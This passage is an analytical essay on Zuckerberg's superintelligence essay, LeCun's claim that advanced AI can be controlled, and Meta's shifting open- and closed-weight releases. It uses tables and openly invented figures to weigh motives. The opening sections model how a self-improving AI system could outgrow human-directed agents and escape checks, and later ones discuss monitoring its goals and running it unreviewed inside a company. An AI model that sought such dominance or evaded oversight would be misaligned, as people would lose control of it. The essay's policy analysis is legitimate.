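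His own figure shows that a majority may not be enough. Let s be the self-improving system's share of the world's computing power, and k the number of times more efficiently it uses that power than everyone else does. Its share of the effective total is

k × s / (k × s + 1 − s)

Suppose people direct 90% of the computing power, so that s is 10%.

| Efficiency advantage (k) | Self-improving system's share of the effective total |
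|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 100 | 92% |

At an advantage of 100, the system would need only about 1% of the computing power to match everyone else.

The balance could survive if the improvements spread quickly to the agents that people use. Suppose the system doubles its efficiency at a steady rate, and everyone else gets each improvement after a delay. With 90% of the computing power, people have nine times as much as the system, so they stay ahead as long as the delay is shorter than about 3.2 doublings (2^3.2 is about 9). That gives them more than three years to catch up if efficiency doubles every year, but about three months if it doubles every month. Zuckerberg writes that the industry copies innovations within months, which would be fast enough for yearly doubling but might not be for monthly doubling.

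This is probably the best argument for open weights that one can build from the essay, since publishing a model shortens the delay for everybody. The argument works only if laboratories publish their most advanced systems soon after building them. It also assumes that people can direct the improved agents once they have them.

Zuckerberg offers two other safeguards. The first is that several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at about the same time, so their systems could check one another. He admits that this would depend on some of them being benevolent, and that nobody may be able to count on it. The second is that laboratories should carefully watch such a system's objectives and their own ability to control it, then "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. This is sound advice, but it means controlling an individual machine, so in the case that worries him most,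 he relies on the kind of alignment that his argument was meant to make less important.

### Control by design or by numbers

LeCun wants to build control into each machine, through objectives that people set and guardrails that nobody can change. If he is right, one such machine would be safe even if it were the only one in the world. Zuckerberg thinks a single superintelligence would be dangerous no matter how well its developers designed it, and he looks for safety in the relations among many superintelligences.

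Zuckerberg and LeCun also disagree about what kind of AI is acceptable. Zuckerberg writes that an AI that is improving itself is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and that this is not inherently harmful as long as people keep the balance of power. (The definition is odd, since a company could presumably set the goals of an AI that improves itself.) LeCun would consider a machine that chose its own goals a design failure.

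Zuckerberg and LeCun do agree on openness. Zuckerberg's second and third premises expand on LeCun's remark about the good guys' AI police, which does not depend on the claim that advanced AI can be controlled.

Zuckerberg still needs some kind of controllability, because an agent does not protect its owner from anyone if the owner cannot direct it. He assumes that language models have the controllability LeCun hopes to engineer, although LeCun considers such models intrinsically unsafe. Meta says in its launch post for Wonder that the model "checks in before taking important actions". It also acknowledges there that it cannot foresee, during training, every situation a personal agent will have to handle. Meta was praising the model's versatility, but the same difficulty underlies LeCun's objection to relying on fine-tuning.

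Meta's return to open weights is poor support for LeCun's thesis, because Muse Spark Open is not the kind of system he says people can control. It may prove harmless only because it is too weak to cause much harm. If it causes a disaster, LeCun can fairly answer that he had warned against relying on language models. He can take some satisfaction that Zuckerberg still shares much of his case for openness eight months after LeCun left Meta.

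### Labs that keep their models to themselves

Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", even if they cite responsibility and safety. Kitson reports that Zuckerberg made a similar point about competitors on a podcast. Within about two months of the essay, Meta launched Muse Wonder with private weights, and Wang cited security as a reason for keeping the company's most advanced technology closed.

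Whether this is hypocrisy depends on what "keeping them for themselves" means. If it means using a model only internally, Meta was not doing that with Wonder, since developers could pay for access, but neither are OpenAI and Anthropic with any model they sell. If it means keeping the weights private, Meta was doing what it warned others against. On either reading, the only relevant difference is that Meta also publishes a weaker model.

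The narrower reading makes better sense of the essay, because Zuckerberg worries about a superintelligence that no other system can check, and customers with access to a model can at least use it against someone else's model. His plan for self-improvement comes closer to the danger he describes, because Meta and the other laboratories would each give part of their computing power to a system that improves itself, and he does not promise that outsiders could use or examine that system.

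The essay also gives a hint about why Meta had stopped publishing its best models. Zuckerberg writes that Meta will soon go back to releasing "some open source models" because its superintelligence lab is now established. He does not say that Meta had been held back by a safety problem it has since solved. The word "some" leaves him free to choose which models to release.

### What the board approves

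Zuckerberg writes that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors will therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is an improvement on the April framework, under which Wang approved deployments of models that his own lab had built. Directors from outside the lab can ask for evidence, put their objections in writing and make it awkward for managers to relax a rule just before a launch.

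It is less clear how much further their power goes. Zuckerberg says they will review each release, but doesn't say whether they can stop one. He controls about 61% of Meta's votes, according to *Meta Sees Red Agenda*. Hillary Sale, a professor of corporate governance at Georgetown University, is among those who contend there that this makes him immune from the board's input. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of directors to be independent, but they use the stock exchange's definition, which a director can meet while still owing the seat to Zuckerberg's votes. Zuckerberg acknowledges in the essay that Meta is founder-controlled, and answers that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases. He encourages them to adopt similar arrangements.

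The directors' new role also begins only when Meta wants to release a model. That suits misuse, where most of the danger comes from the people who get access. It suits loss of control much less well, since that is about as likely, according to Meta's own framework, when a model is used only inside the company as when it is released. Unless the criteria cover more than the essay indicates, Meta could run a self-improving system in its own data centres for years without having to bring it to the board.

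## Which explanation fits Meta's decisions

Zuckerberg's arrangement with the board may produce a record of why Meta releases or withholds each model. For now, outsiders have to infer motives from what the company did and what its leaders said at the time.

| Date | What Meta did | Reason given | What the reason concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Gave LLaMA only to approved researchers | Avoiding another scandal (LeCun) | Business (reputation) |
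| July 2023 | Published Llama 2 | Outsiders would improve it | Business |
| April and July 2024 | Published Llama 3 and 3.1 | An industry standard; dispersed power; little help to attackers | Business and misuse |
| February 2025 | Wrote conditions for withholding models | Weapons, hacking and fraud | Misuse |
| April 2025 | Published two Llama 4 models | Good for developers, Meta and the world | Business |
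| From May 2025 | Held back Llama 4 Behemoth | Weak performance (unnamed insiders) | Business |
| July 2025 | Promised care about what it opens | New dangers; model size; help to competitors | Unspecified safety; business |
| April 2026 | Added loss of control to its framework | Some AI risks need no attacker | Control |
| April 2026 | Kept Muse Spark private | None in the launch post | Unclear |
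| August 2026 | Published Muse Glimmer and promised Muse Spark 1.2 | No single AI should dominate; American leadership | Control and business |
| 12 October 2026 | Kept Muse Wonder private | Security and performance (Wang) | Probably misuse and business |
| 15 October 2026 | Published Muse Spark Open | Wider access; help for safety research | Public benefit, within limits on misuse and control |

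Meta never cited fear of losing control as its reason for keeping a particular model private, though it added the risk to its framework as something to test for. In August, Zuckerberg used the same risk as an argument for giving models away.

The Muse Spark row is the hardest to fill in. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta withheld the weights "citing safety concerns", but names no document or speaker. Shortly before the launch, MediaPost reported that Meta was starting with closed models to manage safety risks and to protect the models' specifications. Neither outlet says which safety risks Meta had in mind.

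### Five explanations and how they score

Meta's leaders may have come to doubt that people can control advanced AI. They may have feared misuse. They may have wanted revenue and an edge over rivals. The people who argued for openness may have lost influence. Or the policy may always have been conditional, and Meta's models became capable enough to meet the condition. More than one of these explanations can be true. All five start from the open releases of 2023 and 2024, so the scoring begins with Meta's decisions in 2025.

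| Explanation | Framework, February 2025 | Letter, July 2025 | Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Reopening, August 2026 | Wonder closed, Spark opened, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about control | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Against | Neutral |
| Fear of misuse | For | For | For | Neutral | For |
| Revenue and an edge | Neutral | For | For | For | For |
| Advocates lost influence | Against | For | For | Against | Neutral |
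| Condition reached | For | For | For | Against | For |

If Meta's leaders doubted that they could control advanced AI, they would worry about building it at all, since Meta itself considers loss of control about equally likely under any type of deployment. They would probably limit what the company trains and runs internally, and have some sympathy for proposals to slow down. Zuckerberg has shown no such sympathy. In September 2026 he argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make AI safe (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). In October he again rejected a coordinated slowdown, in an interview with the Financial Times (Forlini, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026). 凤凰网's *Meta发布Muse Wonder模型 扎克伯格称已追上AI前沿竞争对手 OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the interview, reports that he played down warnings about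 AI running out of control.

Zuckerberg would have reason to sound confident whatever he believed, because Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. He does sound doubtful in one passage of his August essay, where he writes that it is unclear whether anyone can "rely on superintelligence not directed by people". But he concludes that people should direct most superintelligence, which assumes they can.

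If fear of misuse explained Meta's decisions, Meta would withhold the models most useful to attackers, and it did. Muse Spark had a high rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and Forlini reports that the testing firm Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks. Meta would also publish its tests before it published weights, but its record on this is poor. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that Meta had released Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own framework, and in October 2026 Meta published Muse Spark Open before publishing the model's full evaluation report.

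It is difficult to tell whether concern about misuse or about revenue explains Meta's decisions, because the model a hacker would most want is usually also the one customers will pay most for. It would be easier to tell if Meta had to decide whether to release a dangerous model with no commercial value, or a valuable model that was harmless. It has not yet had to make such a decision in public.

### The commercial case

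Most analysts who have tried to explain Meta's moves favour business motives. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* points out that closed models give a company more control over how it makes money, and that Zuckerberg's claim that openness cost Meta no revenue dates from before Meta felt it was falling behind. *Life After Llama* reads Muse Spark as an investment in the capabilities that matter most for Meta's products. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* says Meta closed its models to chase OpenAI and Anthropic, then reopened because running AI had become expensive and businesses wanted control of their models.

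Patience (2026) gives the fullest version in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. He argues that every developer has already paid for its training runs, so the relevant cost of publishing is the revenue it gives up. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising and would not have sold much access to a model as small as Muse Glimmer. It also avoids paying for requests that customers run on their own hardware. But Meta learns nothing about how people use downloaded copies, and it values that information enough to offer developers a steep discount in exchange for permission to train on their prompts and the model's answers.

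Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights on 5 August 2026 without mentioning open source, then promised five days later to publish the weights. Patience stresses this timing, which he thinks looks like a reaction to something. But Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the accompanying 6,500-word essay as part of a coordinated campaign that included a newspaper article the month before, so Meta had probably decided to publish the weights before 5 August. In either case, five days is too short a time for Meta to have learned much about the model's dangers. Nolan suspects that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors.

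There was also a gap in the market for a strong Western open model. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. He also counts more than 20 Chinese open models that are better than the best Western one, leaving aside Muse Spark Open and the first model from Reflection, another American company.

The business explanation can fit almost any decision, since a company can open a model to build a market and close one to exploit it. It therefore deserves credit only for its specific predictions that Meta should sell what it can, delay what it gives away and write licences that protect its income. Meta charges up to $100 a month for its Muse assistant, which Muse Wonder will power, and 凤凰网 reports that it will sell the strongest version of Wonder directly to businesses. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires companies with large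 revenues to make a separate agreement, although a company's revenue does not affect how dangerous its copy of the model is.

The delay also fits this explanation. Zuckerberg writes in the August essay that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" in AI. If Lambert is right that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training, Meta had the model to itself for 71 days before it published the weights. This may be a coincidence, since the safety training also took time. The original Muse Spark fits less well, because Meta kept it closed for three months while offering access to only a few outside developers. Meta could still have been protecting the model as an advantage for its own apps.

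### Changes of personnel and an old condition

Fortune dates Meta's turn away from open source to the Scale AI deal, after which Wang reorganised the company's AI work. This explanation fits the letter and the decision to make Muse Spark closed, but not the earlier framework or the later reopening. Wang himself confirmed that Muse Spark 1.2 would have an open version.

Fortune (2025) observed that Zuckerberg had left himself "some wiggle room" in his 2024 podcast remarks. This explains why Meta broke no promise when it closed Muse Spark, but it does little to predict Meta's decisions, because a policy that permits every decision makes none of them more likely. Meta also notes in the framework that final decisions may take account of "additional factors" outside it, so a model that passes every safety test can still stay private for reasons Meta does not have to give.

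The testable part of this explanation is the claim that Meta's models had reached the condition. A fixed limit on capability does not fit Meta's decisions, because Meta withheld Muse Spark in April and then published a more capable model in October. The explanation therefore holds only if the limit rose between those releases. It may have risen, since a new release adds less danger once Chinese developers have published stronger models, but Meta has not said that this was its reasoning.

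Revenue and an edge over rivals therefore explain Meta's decisions best. Fear of misuse probably also played some part, especially with Muse Wonder. Doubt about control explains the decisions least well, because it predicts restrictions that Meta did not impose and does not predict the reopening.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

Other developers' choices help distinguish these motives. On 5 August 2025, six days after Zuckerberg's letter, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If a company's release policy revealed its leaders' views about whether advanced AI can be controlled, we would expect OpenAI to have been among the last developers to publish weights.

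Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed. Meta did much the same in October 2026 with Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open. The two companies' leaders talk about the danger very differently, but both now sell access to their best model and give away a weaker one. This favours a commercial explanation, though a company concerned about misuse would also keep back its strongest model.

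OpenAI also took misuse seriously without relying on secrecy. Before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by training it further on biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, but that it might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. Meta left out this kind of test for Code World Model.

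The Chinese company Moonshot went further and changed the model itself. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after launching the model, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

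Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible gain of 57.5, or about a sixth. This may have been a sincere but limited precaution, since general programming skill probably carries over to hacking. It may also have been good business, because few customers pay for attack skills and many would be reassured that a Chinese model has fewer of them. Either way, a developer that fears misuse can remove the dangerous material and still publish the weights, so fear alone does not explain Meta's choice when it closes a model.

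Moonshot's release also makes withholding a model less effective as a security measure for Meta, because an attacker who cannot download Muse Wonder can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Closing a model is some evidence of doubt about control, because leaders with such doubts would be more likely to do it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that before April 2026 one gave a 30% chance that Meta's leaders doubt advanced AI is controllable. Suppose also that they would close their flagship with a probability of 80% if they have such doubts, and 60% if they do not. After the closing of Muse Spark, the chance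 that they doubt is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

Now suppose leaders with doubts would resume publishing weights with a probability of 40%, and leaders without doubts with a probability of 60%. After the reopening, the figure is

0.364 × 0.4 / (0.364 × 0.4 + 0.636 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

Taken together, the two decisions leave the estimate slightly below where it started.

The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the leaders have doubts, their closing one model makes them neither more nor less likely to open another. This is probably false. On the day Meta closed Muse Spark, Zuckerberg promised new open models, so both decisions may belong to a single plan to sell the newest model and publish an older one. In that case, the decisions are only one piece of evidence. If leaders with doubts were just as likely to adopt the plan as leaders without them, the figure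 would stay at 30%.

Other inputs give quite different answers. Each pair lists the probability if the leaders have doubts, then the probability if they do not.

| Assumption | Start | Closing | Reopening | After closing | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 80% / 60% | 40% / 60% | 36% | 28% |
| Few companies close without doubts | 30% | 90% / 30% | 40% / 60% | 56% | 46% |
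| Reopening tells us nothing | 30% | 80% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Doubters almost never reopen | 30% | 80% / 60% | 10% / 60% | 36% | 9% |
| Lower starting point | 10% | 80% / 60% | 40% / 60% | 13% | 9% |

Only the ratio within each pair matters. Meta's closing of Muse Spark would be strong evidence of doubt only if companies without doubts rarely closed their best models, which is hard to maintain when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to closed flagship models. The third row still deserves some weight, because publishing an older model while keeping stronger ones private may be weak evidence of confidence.

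### From what leaders believe to what is true

Even if Meta's leaders do have doubts, LeCun's thesis might still be true. Judging the thesis by Meta's conduct means inferring the leaders' beliefs from the company's actions, then inferring from those beliefs whether the thesis is true, and the evidence weakens at each step.

Take the reading that treats closing as the strongest evidence, in which leaders close with a probability of 90% if they have doubts and 30% if they do not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they would have doubts with a probability of 40% if the thesis is false and 20% if it is true. The probability that they close a model is then

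- if the thesis is false: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%
- if the thesis is true: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%

Someone who began at 50% should now put the probability that the thesis is false at 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.42), or about 56%. The estimate rises by only six points, even though closing is three times as likely under doubt and doubt is twice as likely if the thesis is false. The reopening would lower the estimate somewhat.

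The figures of 40% and 20% may also be too generous. Meta's leaders have seen unreleased models and internal test results, so their opinions have some value. But those models are language models, which LeCun already considers unsafe. If the people building them privately came to agree with him, that would support his criticism of language models but would be weak evidence about a machine that plans under guardrails.

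People can also condemn Meta's course without denying that AI can be controlled. In Fortune (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause. But he recommended "controllable AI tools" as the alternative. He would presumably disagree with LeCun about how capable those tools can safely become.

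### Can a hedge count against the thesis?

One can still reasonably argue that the retreat counts against LeCun. Meta had unusually strong reasons to stay open. It made its money from advertising, it had built its reputation among developers on Llama, and its chief executive had published an essay explaining why openness suited the company. It had also employed LeCun, the best-known advocate of controllable AI, for 12 years, so its leaders had heard the argument from the person best able to make it. If they had found it convincing, one might expect them to say that engineers would keep future systems safe and that Meta could go on publishing. Instead Zuckerberg warned of new dangers and began to hedge. Because this went against Meta's interest in staying open, it is stronger evidence of what its leaders believed than a decision that served that interest would have been.

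The best reply is that Meta's interests had changed by the time it withheld the weights of a flagship model. It was preparing to sell access to its models and needed to justify enormous spending, so withholding a model that might earn money was no longer a sacrifice. Patience notes that Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was 91% lower than a year earlier.

A hedge also takes very little doubt, because only publication is irreversible. Suppose waiting costs Meta $1 billion in lost goodwill and outside improvements, and publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous would cost it $100 billion. Waiting is then worthwhile if it would avert such a release with a probability of more than

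1 / 100 = 1%

Leaders who were 95% sure that future systems would be controllable could reasonably hedge on those terms. So could leaders who had no worries about control but a small worry about terrorists, a risk that LeCun's thesis does not cover.
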